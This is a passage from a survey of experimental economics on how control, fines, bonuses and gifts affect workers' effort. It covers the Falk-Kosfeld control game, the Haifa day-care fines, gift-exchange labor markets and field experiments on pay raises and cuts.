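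The low figure of 19.8 in the consent treatment seems to come from agents who had asked for the minimum and been refused. When neither player had asked for it, agents gave 27.0, much as in the other treatments. Those who had been refused appear to have given less, though this estimate is only marginally significant. They may have suspected that a partner who refused the minimum had planned to give nothing if he became the agent. If so, declining to control made the principal seem evasive here, although it made him seem trusting in the standard game.

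Participants' reactions to control also varied with how often they had imposed it themselves. As principals in the standard treatment, half of them imposed the minimum at least two thirds of the time. When someone else controlled these frequent controllers, they gave about as much as before, while those who had controlled less often gave about 6 points less. Kessler and Leider suggest that a chief executive could therefore safely control middle managers who control their own staff. That is a large extrapolation from a game in which students swap roles, and frequent controllers may give little anyway and so have little to withdraw.

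Participants did not learn to avoid control. In pairs with an agreement, principals in the standard treatment asked for the minimum more often in the last five rounds than in the first five, although doing so lost them money on average. This fits Falk and Kosfeld's guess that disappointed principals would start to control if the game went on.

### Close and distant relationships

Two teams tested Frey's prediction about personal relationships by creating some closeness in the laboratory before people played Falk and Kosfeld's game, with different results. Masella and colleagues (2014) sorted participants into groups by their taste in paintings and had the groups compete in a quiz. Control worked about equally well whether the principal belonged to the agent's own group or the other. Riener and Wiederhold (2016) had some participants first play a coordination game together, while others did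 a task alone. Control reduced effort more among those who had played together.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, suggest that the difference arises because members of a team who have done well together have had a chance to judge one another, unlike people who merely like the same painter. An agent whose teammate controls her knows that he has already seen how she behaves.

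An earlier experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008) also supports Frey. Agents did a real task, and principals chose how likely an audit of their output would be. Tighter monitoring reduced effort only in pairs who had talked face to face for five minutes and stayed together. The disciplining effect of monitoring was larger than the crowding-out in both kinds of pairs.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer varied distance by randomly assigning participants from one pool to play in a laboratory or over the internet, as a rough model of working at the office or at home. Agents chose an effort from 1 to 10, and principals could either leave that choice free or enforce a minimum of 2 or 3. Everyone played repeatedly, but an agent's behavior could not affect later partners, so agents had no reason to build a reputation.

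Effort rose with the level of control in both settings, and it rose more online. Agents whom the principal left free made less effort online than in the laboratory, which suggests that trust earned principals more when they were physically closer to their agents. This supports Frey's view that control does more harm in closer relationships, but not his expectation that the harm there outweighs the good. Principals earned most with the highest level of control in both settings, and they often chose it.

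Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer concede that they changed several things at once. Online participants were more anonymous and farther apart, and they could do something else while they played. In both settings, the principal could see the agent's effort perfectly, which managers of remote staff complain they cannot do. The experiment therefore contradicts the common advice to manage remote workers through trust, but only for jobs whose output is easy to measure.

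### Why control might backfire

In most explanations of hidden costs, agents infer something from the principal's decision to control. The explanations differ on what agents infer, and so on when control should be harmless.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that the principal may know more than the agent about how burdensome the work is for the agent. A bonus offer or a threat then suggests to the agent that the job is worse than it looks. If so, control should lower effort only where the agent has something to learn about the job. Agents in the Zurich game don't, because they read in the instructions that each point they give costs them one point. The theory may be right about new employees, but it cannot explain the laboratory result.

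In Dirk Sliwka's 2007 theory of norms, some people want to behave as others do but are unsure whether most others are selfish or fair. If the principal knows more about this than they do, they take control as a sign that selfishness is common and behave more selfishly themselves. Control should therefore do no harm when the principal knows no more than the agent. Kessler and Leider consider this prediction false for their game. Their participants took both roles and had the same information, and control still backfired in the standard treatment. An agent's own consent also changed how he behaved, although it gave him no new information about others. Sliwka's explanation remains plausible for a company, where a manager has seen many employees and a newcomer has seen none.

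Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson argued in 2008 that people want others, especially generous people, to think well of them. In their model, selfish people also tend to expect others to be selfish, so an agent who faces control concludes that the principal is probably selfish and no longer cares what the principal thinks of him. The theory implies that control should reduce effort less when the minimum also binds the principal, since imposing it is then a weaker sign of selfishness.

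The payoffs from a mutual minimum explain why. Let s be the share of partners who would give nothing when free. A player who chooses a mutual minimum of 4 has an even chance of becoming the principal, and a principal gains 8 points if the partner is one of these, so the expected gain is ½ × 8 × s = 4s. A generous player who would have given 40 anyway loses nothing by choosing the minimum. A selfish player has an even chance of becoming the agent and having to give 4, which reduces his expected net gain to 4s − 2. He will want the minimum only if he thinks that more than half of the others are selfish too.

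Kessler and Leider find that this theory fits their data best, but they did not design the experiment to test it, and the fit depends on how much people are assumed to care about esteem. The theory's main support comes from the consent treatment, since the loss in the mutual treatment was not clearly smaller than in the standard one.

Ferdinand von Siemens explained the loss through reciprocity in 2013. In his model, people return kindness. Control harms a selfish agent by taking away his most profitable choices, so a principal who leaves the agent free is being kind, and reciprocal agents reward him for it. Kessler and Leider object that a mutual minimum should then make no difference, because economists do not usually treat what people do to themselves as kind or unkind. The mutual treatment did not clearly differ from the standard one, which weakens this objection. As the theory implies,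 agents in both of Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's settings responded positively when principals left them free. The main evidence against the theory comes from Zurich, where agents whose principal had chosen to trust them gave no more than agents whose minimum came from the rules.

Schnedler and Vadovic rely on guilt instead. In their model, the agent believes that the principal expects him to give some amount μ, and feels guilty if he gives less. His utility is

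120 − x − θ × max{0, 2(μ − x)}

where θ is the strength of his guilt. Each further point that he gives costs him 1 and, as long as x is below μ, reduces his guilt by 2θ. If θ is at least one half, he does best to give exactly μ. An agent who thinks that a trusting principal expects 30 and a controlling one expects 12 will give 30 and 12. Control is harmless if it does not lower the amount that the agent thinks the principal expects.

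The two economists define legitimate control as control that does not lower this amount. By this definition, only illegitimate control has hidden costs, so their experiment could not have refuted that claim. It did test their guess about which kinds of control agents find legitimate, and the results supported it. They did not measure how much agents thought the principal expected, so they could not observe the step on which the model depends.

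The computer variation does not help to choose between theories based on the principal's motives or expectations, because all of them allow for a milder reaction when the principal has an innocent reason to control. The version in which agents could take the principal's points is harder for these theories to explain, because the payoffs were the same as in the basic game and a theory based only on payoffs gives no reason for a difference. People evidently come to the game with some idea of who owns what, and they resent a principal who insists on a gift more than one who protects her own money.

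## Fines and penalties added to an agreement

Unlike an enforced minimum, a fine leaves all of the agent's choices open. It makes some of them more expensive, so anyone willing to pay can carry on as before. Under standard theory, people do less of whatever becomes more expensive. The best-known contrary evidence comes from parents who picked up their children late.

### The day-care centers in Haifa

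Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centers in one part of Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and parents rarely came after 4:30. The contract parents signed did not mention lateness, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centers then posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The managers, who owned the centers, added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money, so the teachers who waited got nothing. Twelve weeks later, the centers withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centers never had a fine.

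The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per center per week, calculated from the figures for each center.

| Centers | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centers. The average increased gradually, to 12.3 late pick-ups per center per week in the first four weeks of the fine, and then settled at about twice the original level. Most pick-ups were still on time. In a center with 34 children, which has about 170 pick-ups in a five-day week, roughly one in 21 was late before the fine and one in ten during it.

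The fine was small but not trivial. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about what a babysitter would have charged for that time. The fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

### Was the fine simply cheap?

The fine's low price cannot explain the result on its own. Lateness had been free before, and raising its price from 0 to 10 shekels should not make anyone more likely to be late. The fine must have weakened something else that had kept parents on time. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two accounts of what that was.

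One of them assumes that parents are selfish but uncertain. Since the contract did not cover lateness, a parent might have feared that a manager who lost patience would expel the child. When she responded with a small fine instead, parents concluded that she would do nothing worse. Let v be what one late pick-up is worth to a parent, p the chance that it leads to expulsion, and L the loss if it does. Before the fine, he comes late when

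v > pL

and once he no longer fears expulsion, he comes late when

v > f

where f is the fine. If p was 1 percent and L was 2,000 shekels, the expected loss had been 20 shekels, and a fine of 10 made lateness cheaper. This parent is only calculating. The fine does not cost the center any goodwill, because he had none.

The other account relies on social norms. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as kindly doing them a favor, and did not want to take advantage of her. With a fine, her time became a service they could buy as often as they liked. Suppose a parent's guilt about lateness was worth g before the fine and a smaller amount, h, after it. He used to come late when v was above g, and now does so when v is above f + h. If his guilt fell from 20 shekels to 5, a fine of 10 would lower the total cost of lateness from 20 to 15. This is crowding-out, in which the fine weakens a motive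 that had cost the center nothing.

Both accounts imply that a large enough fine reduces lateness. In the examples, the fine would have to exceed 20 shekels for the calculating parent and 15 for the one who feels guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini agree. They mention that many American day-care centers charge a large late fee that grows with the delay, and that few parents there seem to be late, though they did not measure this.

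If parents learned from the fine that the manager is mild, they should keep coming late after it is removed, because they still know this. On the social account, parents felt they were buying a service, so they should show restraint again once the teacher's time is free. Parents kept coming late, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to make the social account fit.

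Gneezy and Rustichini support the social account with an experiment in which they paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those offered no extra money. The participants had no reason to fear expulsion, so the small payment cannot have worked by easing that fear. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their day-care data cannot refute either account.

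### Doubts about the day-care study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had taken place as described. In remarks quoted in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, he said that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. He also blamed behavioral economists for publicizing the result without scrutiny. His objections concern the quality of the data and do not show that the result was wrong.

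The two economists repeated the study with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) covers ten centers over 18 weeks, again with a fine of 10 shekels in six of them. Lateness rose again, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Records for individual families showed that those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most, which suggests that the fine mainly weakened the restraint of people who already found lateness convenient. The report is a few pages long, and they promise a fuller analysis in it. Because they also ran the original study, this is not an independent replication.

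Other researchers have described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how they would behave. Participants said they would be late less often under a fine and would return to their old habits once it ended. Their answers are weak evidence about real parents, because people in Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' experiments reacted differently to control when no money was at stake.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants accepted a contract to do a real task and received their pay at once. If they then failed to do the work, they kept the pay but their partner had more to do. Neither a small fine payable to the partner nor a larger one in proportion to the extra work changed average performance, but participants who had scored as caring about others did less under a fine, and selfish ones did more.

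When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the caring participants did more work than when there was no fine. They could no longer see the money as compensation to their partner for the extra work. This supports the idea that people treat a fine as a price when the injured party receives it. By the same reasoning, a day-care center that gave its late fees to charity might have had fewer late parents.

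*Fee vs Fine* offers less support for the idea that a price gives people permission. Participants could take money and faced a penalty of the same size, charged either beforehand as a fee or afterwards as a fine. On that idea, the fee should have encouraged taking more than the fine did, but the fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. Some participants took more when they faced a penalty and others stopped taking altogether, so the average again depended on the mix of people.

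### Fines in contracts for effort

Unlike a day-care center, whose parents are its customers, an employer also decides what to pay. In *Do incentive contracts crowd out voluntary cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter (2001) set up a laboratory market in which principals offered agents a payment and asked for a certain effort. In one version, agents who gave less faced no penalty. In the other, the principal could write a fine into the contract for agents who were caught falling short in a check.

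Crowding-out was so strong that contracts with fines created less total value than those without any incentive. Principals still preferred the contracts with fines because they kept a much larger share of the smaller total. To use invented numbers, if a contract without a fine creates 60 points and the agent gets 40, the principal earns 20. If a contract with a fine creates only 45 points but the agent gets 15, the principal earns 30.

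A principal who sets the agents' pay, unlike the one in Falk and Kosfeld's basic game, can offset lost goodwill by lowering that pay. The agents then bear the hidden cost, and the principal has no reason to give up the fine even if he fully understands its effects. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, by Gächter et al., also reports crowding-out in experiments of this general type.

### Threats that a principal withholds

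Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach reported in 2003 that a principal could benefit from having a fine available and choosing not to use it. In their game, principal and agent each started with 10 units of money. The principal sent the agent anything from 0 to 10 units, the experimenter tripled that amount, and the agent decided how much to return. The principal also stated how much he wanted back. In one condition this was only a request. In the other, he could also threaten, before the agent chose, to fine the agent 4 units for returning less than he requested.

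Agents returned about 41 percent of the tripled amount when no threat was possible, about 48 percent when the principal could have made the threat but did not, and about 30 percent when he made it. At these rates, a principal who sent all 10 units would get back about 12 if he could not make the threat, about 14 if he could but did not, and about 9, less than he sent, if he did.

The fine was too small to enforce most large requests. An agent who cares only about money and faces a request for 15 units returns nothing and pays the fine of 4. He also returns nothing without the threat, so the fine cannot make him return less. The drop from 41 to 30 percent must therefore have come from people who would have returned something voluntarily. The same reasoning was used to identify control-averse agents in the Zurich game, and it separates crowding-out from financial calculation more clearly than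 the day-care data do.

The effect of the threat also depended on how much the principal asked for. The threat almost destroyed cooperation when he asked for an amount that would leave him with most of the gain, but when he asked for a fair division, threatened agents returned about as much as others did.

Resentment of the principal is not the only possible explanation. Daniel Houser and three colleagues ran a similar game in 2008 in which either the principal or chance decided whether the agent faced a threat. Agents reacted the same way in both cases. Without a threat, they typically returned something, but less than requested. With a threat, most returned nothing if the request was large compared with the fine, and most returned exactly the requested amount if the request was small. The fine seems to have led people to compare two sums of money instead of considering what would be decent.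 The agents' indifference to the source of the threat is hard to reconcile with Falk and Kosfeld's result that agents minded a minimum only when the principal had imposed it.

Houser's experiment also gives a rule for when penalties restore compliance. Both selfish and fair-minded people will comply if the fine is larger than the amount requested. A smaller fine gives selfish people no reason to comply and may remove fair-minded people's sense of obligation. A principal who intends to use a penalty should therefore set a large fine or request a small amount.

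Withholding a threat works only if the agent knows that the principal had one, because a principal who cannot punish reveals nothing by not punishing. Giving up a usable fine is risky, since a selfish agent who would have returned up to 4 units to avoid it may now return nothing. Agents can reasonably take this as a sign of trust, and returning 48 percent instead of 41 looks like a reward for it, although Falk and Kosfeld found no such reward in Zurich. The principals in Fehr and Rockenbach's game chose for themselves whether to threaten, so those who refrained may have sent or asked for different amounts, which may explain some of the gap.

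Even at face value, the figures do not imply that principals benefit from having the option to threaten a fine. If a share s of them use the threat, the average return is 30s + 48(1 − s) percent, which falls below 41 percent once s exceeds about 0.39, and most principals did use the threat.

Experienced managers behaved similarly. A 2004 study by Fehr and John List compared chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry with Costa Rican students in a similar game. The executives trusted more and returned more than the students. In both groups, agents returned the most when the principal could have threatened them but chose not to, and the least when he made the threat. Most executives and most students still made the threat, although the executives did so less often.

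### Trust, fines and bonuses

In a later experiment, published in 2007, Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt let principals choose the form of the contract. There were three kinds of contract, and each session offered two of them. Agents chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the principal, and the cost to the agent rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 20 at the highest.

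Under a trust contract, the principal paid a fixed wage and asked for a certain effort but could not enforce it. Under an incentive contract, he also spent 10 on a check that caught a shirking agent one time in three, who then paid a fine of up to 13. Under a bonus contract, he paid a wage and announced a bonus for good work, but could withhold the bonus after seeing the effort.

Even the maximum fine could not make a selfish agent choose an effort above 4. Its expected cost to a shirker was 13/3, or about 4.3, while an effort of 4 cost the agent 4 and an effort of 5 cost 6. An effort of 4 produced 40 − 4 − 10 = 26 units of value after the costs of the effort and the check. Trust could produce up to 100 − 20 = 80 units if agents honored it by choosing the highest effort.

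Many agents accepted a generous wage and put in little effort in return, and principals who had to choose between relying on trust and threatening a fine mostly switched to the fine. When principals could choose between a bonus and a fine, nearly nine out of ten contracts offered the bonus, and agents worked much harder for it than under the threat of a fine.

The trust contract relies on the agent's fairness because the principal pays a high wage in advance, while the bonus contract relies on the principal's fairness in paying the bonus. Even a selfish agent will work for a bonus if enough principals are fair. An effort of 7 cost 10 units, so with an announced bonus of 25 it was worthwhile for anyone who expected the principal to pay at least 40 percent of the time. Fehr and Falk argue more generally that motives such as reciprocity can create very powerful incentives.

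Fehr and Gächter found that contracts without incentives created more value than contracts with fines, but in the later experiment they created less. In both experiments, principals earned more with a fine than by relying on trust alone. A bonus let principals avoid choosing between the two, though it too contained a penalty, since the principal could keep the money if the work was poor. Real employers also have reason to pay an announced bonus because they usually need the same people again the following year.

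## Gift exchange: does higher pay bring more work?

Akerlof's theory implies that workers respond to good pay with more effort even when nobody can make them. But in Fehr, Klein and Schmidt's experiment, many agents took a generous fixed wage and put in little effort. Extra effort in return for good pay is common in laboratory markets but much harder to find in short real jobs.

### A labor market in the laboratory

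One of the earliest tests is *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993), by Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl. Principals offered wages, agents accepted or ignored them, and each agent who accepted then chose an effort level, which the principal could not enforce. Principals offered far more than they needed to, expecting good work in return, and on average they got it. After twelve rounds, the average wage was still well above the lowest possible wage.

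In a follow-up, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, used a similar design with 40 agents and 27 principals, all students in Vienna. Each principal could hire one agent per round, so some agents always went without a job. The two sides sat in separate rooms, linked by telephone, and never learned whom they were dealing with. The participants knew the game as a market for a good, with buyers, sellers, prices and quality, but its payoffs also describe a job. With w for the wage, x for effort and c(x) for the cost of effort to the agent, they are

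agent's payoff = w − 30 − c(x)

principal's payoff = (126 − w) × x

Effort runs from 0.1 to 1, and its cost to the agent rises from 0 to 18. The 30 is the agent's fixed cost of taking the job. The amounts are in Austrian schillings, which then traded at about ten to the dollar.

A selfish agent chooses an effort of 0.1 at any wage, because more effort only costs money. Principals who expect this should offer 30, and someone will accept because there are more agents than jobs. The principal then earns 96 × 0.1 = 9.6, and the agent earns only a small trading fee that the experimenters paid.

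The average wage was 74. An agent who accepts 74 faces these choices:

| Agent's effort | Cost to the agent | Agent earns | Principal earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 44 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 43 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 42 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 38 | 26.0 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 26 | 52.0 |

If a principal offers a wage of 74 and the agent is selfish, the principal earns 5.2, compared with 9.6 from offering 30. But if the agent chooses an effort of 0.2, which costs the agent one schilling, the principal earns more than 9.6. Fehr and colleagues' estimate of how effort rose with pay implies an effort of about 0.3 at a wage of 74. Both sides then earn more than they would if everyone were selfish.

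This effort depended on pay rather than general goodwill. All ten agents who accepted less than 40 chose the minimum, as did most of those who accepted between 40 and 50. Of the 40 agents, 28 tended to give more when they earned more, nine showed little or no connection, and three gave less. The pattern was statistically clear for 13 of the 28, but many agents had traded too few times for it to be.

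Higher wages were not always profitable. In three of the four sessions, principals averaged between 16 and 21 schillings a round. In the other session they averaged 8.4, less than they would have earned by offering a wage of 30 to selfish agents, because agents there gave little extra effort until wages were very high.

Principals paid well mostly as an investment in agents' effort, rather than out of kindness or fear that agents would refuse a miserly offer. The three economists tested this by having the same participants trade in a second market where the rules fixed the effort. Principals could gain nothing there from an agent's gratitude, and wages fell close to the minimum. Agents received 14 percent of the available surplus, compared with 46 percent when they could choose their effort. Agents did not work hard at low wages, which they should have done if they were trying to keep wages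 high for everyone.

However, showing gratitude is easy in the laboratory. Agents chose their effort from a list of numbers, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cost them 2 of their 44 schillings while giving the principal 10.4 more. They didn't get tired or bored, and they made each decision within minutes of receiving the offer.

### Books and doorsteps

Uri Gneezy, who had run the day-care study with Rustichini, and John List wanted to know whether people respond the same way when they do actual work for hours. For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), they hired students who did not know they were in an experiment for two jobs. Both jobs were one-time, so the students had no position to lose.

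In one of them, 19 students at a university in the American Midwest entered the details of library books into a database for six hours, each working alone. Posters had promised $12 an hour. After hearing what the task was, nine learned they would get $20 instead. The table shows the average number of books each worker entered.

| Part of the day | $12 an hour | $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 minutes | 40.7 | 51.7 |
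| Second 90 minutes | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Third 90 minutes | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Last 90 minutes | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Whole job | 162.0 | 178.6 |

The higher wage raised output at first, but most of the gain was gone by the middle of the day. Over the six hours, the better-paid students entered 10 percent more books for 67 percent more money, so each book cost the employer 67 cents instead of 44.

The decline varied between students. Three of the better-paid students kept up a pace of about 60 books or more in nearly every period. Three others began with 58, 54 and 47 books and finished with 31, 34 and 25. Some people's response to a gift may last, or the three fast students may just have been good typists. Two of the ten students on $12 also averaged 50 books or more per period.

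For the other job, 23 students went door to door in North Carolina on a Saturday to raise money for a research center on natural disasters. They had expected $10 an hour, and that morning 13 of them learned they would get $20. In the three hours before lunch, the better-paid group raised $11.00 an hour and the others $6.40. In the three hours after lunch, the better-paid group raised $7.03 an hour and the others $6.63. Over the whole day, the better-paid group raised $2.50 an hour more than the others, for an extra $10 an hour in wages.

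Gneezy and List think that people respond to an unexpected raise at first, then get used to it, so that $20 becomes the normal wage. Tiredness could produce the same pattern if the better-paid students had worn themselves out in the morning. Thirteen of the fundraisers came back the next day, after a night's rest. The nine on the higher wage raised about $6.50 an hour, compared with nearly $8.50 for the four on the lower wage. This is evidence against the tiredness explanation, though four people are a very small comparison group.

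All the samples are small, as the two economists stress. The early difference in the library is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes in advance that higher pay cannot reduce effort. Without that assumption, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. It is no more certain that the difference later disappeared. The individual records give a rough 95 percent range for the difference in the last 90 minutes of 13 fewer books to 14 more, on an average of 40, so the raise could still have been increasing or reducing output by about a third. The evidence for the decline is stronger because it compares the same people at different hours. Between the first period and the last, the better-paid students' output fell by 11 books on average, and the others' by one.

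### A thermos bottle and a folded banknote

An employer can also give something other than cash. In *The Currency of Reciprocity*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011) hired 139 people to catalog books at a German university for three hours at €12 an hour, again as a one-time job. Before starting, some of them received a surprise gift worth €7, about a fifth of the €36 they had expected. The gifts differed in form, and a computer logged every character they typed.

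| Gift on top of €36 | Workers | Characters typed, compared with no gift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | |
| €7 in cash | 34 | +5.2% |
| Thermos bottle worth €7 | 15 | +24.8% |
| The same bottle with a price tag | 15 | +21.4% |
| Choice between the cash and the bottle | 22 | +24.5% |
| €7 folded into a paper shirt | 18 | +29.3% |

The 5 percent gain from plain cash was too small to distinguish from chance, unlike all the other gains. But workers who received cash made fewer mistakes than those who received nothing, so the money may have made them more careful, if not faster.

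Kube and colleagues conclude that workers who got the bottle were responding to the time and trouble behind the gift. Overestimating the bottle's value does not seem to explain their effort, since showing the price tag barely changed the result. Wanting a bottle does not seem to explain it either. When workers could choose, 18 of 22 took the cash, yet those who had the choice typed about as much as those who got the bottle. The paper shirt also supports the conclusion, since it was the same €7, with the banknote folded by hand and presented with a coin on a card.

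Ellingsen and Johannesson, whose theory of esteem is one explanation for the hidden costs of control, have a model that could explain why the form of a gift might matter. In the model, selfish people find it more burdensome to spend time on others, so a gift that took trouble is better evidence of a kind employer than one that took only money. If this is right, agents judge the principal by a gift much as they do by an enforced minimum.

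The bottle raised the cost of each worker by 19 percent and output by 25 percent, so the employer's cost per character fell by about 4 percent, not counting the time spent wrapping. With plain cash, the cost per character rose by about 13 percent. The higher output from the bottle lasted for the full three hours, whereas Gneezy and List's raise had lost most of its effect by then.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The two bottle groups had 15 people each, and the choice and folded-note groups worked three years later. When the three economists adjusted for age, sex, weekday and room, the advantage of the choice over plain cash was only marginally significant. They also expect a weaker response if an employer gave such gifts regularly, which a three-hour job cannot test.

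### Why the tests disagree

In *Gift Exchange in the Workplace*, the economist Constança Esteves-Sorenson lists eight features of earlier tests that could explain why only some found that higher pay brought extra effort. They are workers' dislike of looking selfish, small samples, raises that were too small, workers already near their limit, tiredness, higher wages attracting more capable people, hopes of being hired again, and the influence of coworkers.

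Some of these can produce extra effort without gratitude. If a poster advertises $20 an hour, better typists may apply, and their extra output will look like a gift to the employer. A worker may also hurry because she hopes for another job or doesn't want to seem greedy to the person who just gave her extra money. Others can hide real gratitude. A worker may not notice a 5 percent raise, and one who is already typing as fast as she can is unable to show her gratitude by working faster.

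Both library experiments avoid several of these problems. The employers announced the extra pay only after hiring, so it could not attract better workers, and nobody worked beside a colleague. Workers on the ordinary wage could also have done more, since similar people typed a quarter more after receiving a bottle. Hopes of rehire are harder to rule out. The employers said the jobs were one-time, but a student might still have hoped for more work, especially at $20 rather than $12. That would make the fast start in Gneezy and List's library partly a matter of self-interest, but the later slowdown would be hard to explain, because a worker who wanted to impress the employer had as much reason to do so in the last hour. The wish not to look selfish may explain more of this pattern, since it would be strongest just after workers received the money and would fade during the day.

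Kessler, who ran the Pennsylvania experiments on control with Leider, looks instead at how the laboratory differs from real jobs. Comparing earlier studies, he found less gift exchange where the firm is richer than the worker and where extra effort benefits the firm little. His own laboratory experiment, which varied both conditions, fits the pattern. In Vienna, each of the first few schillings that effort cost the worker earned the principal about five, and everyone knew the payoffs. Someone who types library records for a university doesn't know what another ten records are worth to it, and may suspect they are worth little. Fundraisers knew exactly how much money they were bringing in, but the better-paid ones slowed down too.

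### Concern for the employer, or a response to the gift

Workers may make an effort without being forced to because they like to be useful, whatever their wage. Gift exchange, in Akerlof's sense, is only the extra effort they make in response to a gift. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, Stefano DellaVigna, John List, Ulrike Malmendier and Gautam Rao hired 446 people for a one-time task to try to separate the two.

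The method relies on piece rates, a fixed payment for each unit that a worker completes. In simplified form, a worker keeps going until the next unit is just worth the trouble:

trouble of the next unit = r + a + αv

Here r is the piece rate, v is what the employer gains from the unit, and α measures how much the worker cares about that gain. The term a is the worker's satisfaction from doing something useful for the employer. It is the same however much the employer gains, but zero if the employer gains nothing.

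Suppose, for illustration, that a worker completes 100 units at 10 cents each when the employer gains nothing, and the same number at 7 cents each when the employer gains 20 cents a unit. Her concern for the employer is then worth 3 cents a unit to her. If she also completes 100 units at 7 cents each when the employer gains 40 cents a unit, the size of the employer's gain makes no difference to her, so α is zero and a is 3 cents. The employer then unexpectedly raises or cuts her pay. If she sees a raise as a gift, a should go up.

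The four economists found that workers did substantially more when the employer stood to gain, but the size of the gain made no difference. So people seem either to follow a norm of doing decent work for an employer or to enjoy doing it, without wanting the employer to be richer. Unexpected pay raises and cuts had little effect on effort.

In a later version, DellaVigna and colleagues distinguish between how fast people work and how much extra work they take on. Gifts did not make people faster but did lead them to do extra work, partly because extra work responds to incentives much more than speed does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gift motivates workers as much as a 20 percent higher piece rate. If a 10 percent higher rate raises speed by only 1 percent, the gift raises speed by 2 percent, too little for an experiment with 19 workers to detect. If the same 10 percent raises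 extra work by 5 percent, the gift raises it by 10 percent.

Experiments that measure only speed can therefore miss gratitude that workers would show by being willing to stay late. The thermos bottle result also becomes more puzzling, because if speed responds weakly to money, a 25 percent gain from a €7 gift implies an enormous increase in motivation. Either cataloging books leaves more room for effort than DellaVigna and colleagues' task did, or the bottle's true effect is smaller than 25 percent. An independent team would have to repeat the experiment with larger groups to settle the question.

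### Pay cuts and pay raises

Many economists believe that workers punish a pay cut more than they reward a raise. Akerlof and Janet Yellen gave a reason in 1990 with the fair wage-effort hypothesis. Each worker has some idea of a fair wage, w*, and effort depends on how the actual wage compares with it:

effort = w/w* if w is below w*, and full effort otherwise

A worker who considers €15 fair makes two thirds of the full effort at €10, full effort at €15, and no more than that at €20. If most people consider their current wage roughly fair, cuts will reduce effort and raises will have little effect, just as plain cash had little effect in the library.

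Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, who ran the thermos bottle experiment, also tested wage cuts and raises in another cataloging job. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2010), they advertised €15 an hour, then paid some workers €10 and others €20. The cut reduced output by more than 20 percent, and the drop lasted, while an equal raise produced no gain. Other workers who were paid for each entry typed considerably more, so those with the raise could have worked faster.

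However, the cut lowered the employer's cost per entry by about 16 percent, because wages fell by a third and output by only somewhat over a fifth. Fehr and Gächter had found something similar with fines, which reduced total value but left principals better off. An employer who needs the work only once might cut pay and accept the resentment.

An employer who needs the same people for years has more to lose from cutting pay. The economist Truman Bewley interviewed business executives about why they rarely cut wages in a recession. According to Gneezy and List's summary of his 1999 book, managers feared that a cut would damage morale and therefore performance, either immediately or when the economy recovered. They thought morale mattered much less for raises, which they valued mainly for keeping staff. These interviews record managers' beliefs, which few had tested by cutting pay.

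DellaVigna and colleagues' workers, by contrast, responded little to either kind of surprise, and if anything they rewarded a raise more than they punished a cut. That study has more participants than Kube and colleagues' and measures concern for the employer directly, so it is a serious objection to the idea that unkind treatment always reduces effort more than kind treatment increases it. In their review *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, Fehr, Lorenz Goette and Christian Zehnder take the middle position that a significant share of people work harder for a fair employer and withhold effort from an unfair one.

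The claim is plausible but not well established. One experiment with equal cuts and raises clearly supports it, as do managers' accounts, but one careful set of estimates contradicts it. The results may differ partly because workers can see a cut as a broken promise. Someone who came expecting €15 and gets €10 may object to that more than to the wage itself, and a raise causes no such grievance. None of these workers had any history with the employer, whereas staff in a company can compare a new wage with last year's and with what the employer led them to expect.

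## High wages and pay disputes in real companies

Jobs that last a few hours can't show how people respond to an employer they depend on for years. Economists can rarely change the pay of a whole factory, so they look for places where pay changed suddenly or a dispute broke out, and compare the work done there with earlier work or with work elsewhere. Three such cases are a raise at Ford, a strike at a tire plant and a series of pay rulings for New Jersey police.

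In each case, a change in the work could come from goodwill toward the employer, fear of losing a good job, better recruits, or retaliation for treatment workers resent.

### Ford's five-dollar day

The Ford Motor Company employed an average of 13,623 people in Detroit in 1913, and 50,448 left during the year. Most did not formally quit. In March, for example, seven in ten of those who left stayed away for five days, and the company then took them off the payroll. About a tenth of the workforce was absent on a typical day. Ford had been dividing the work into small tasks that a newcomer could learn in minutes, and many workers found them exhausting and dull.

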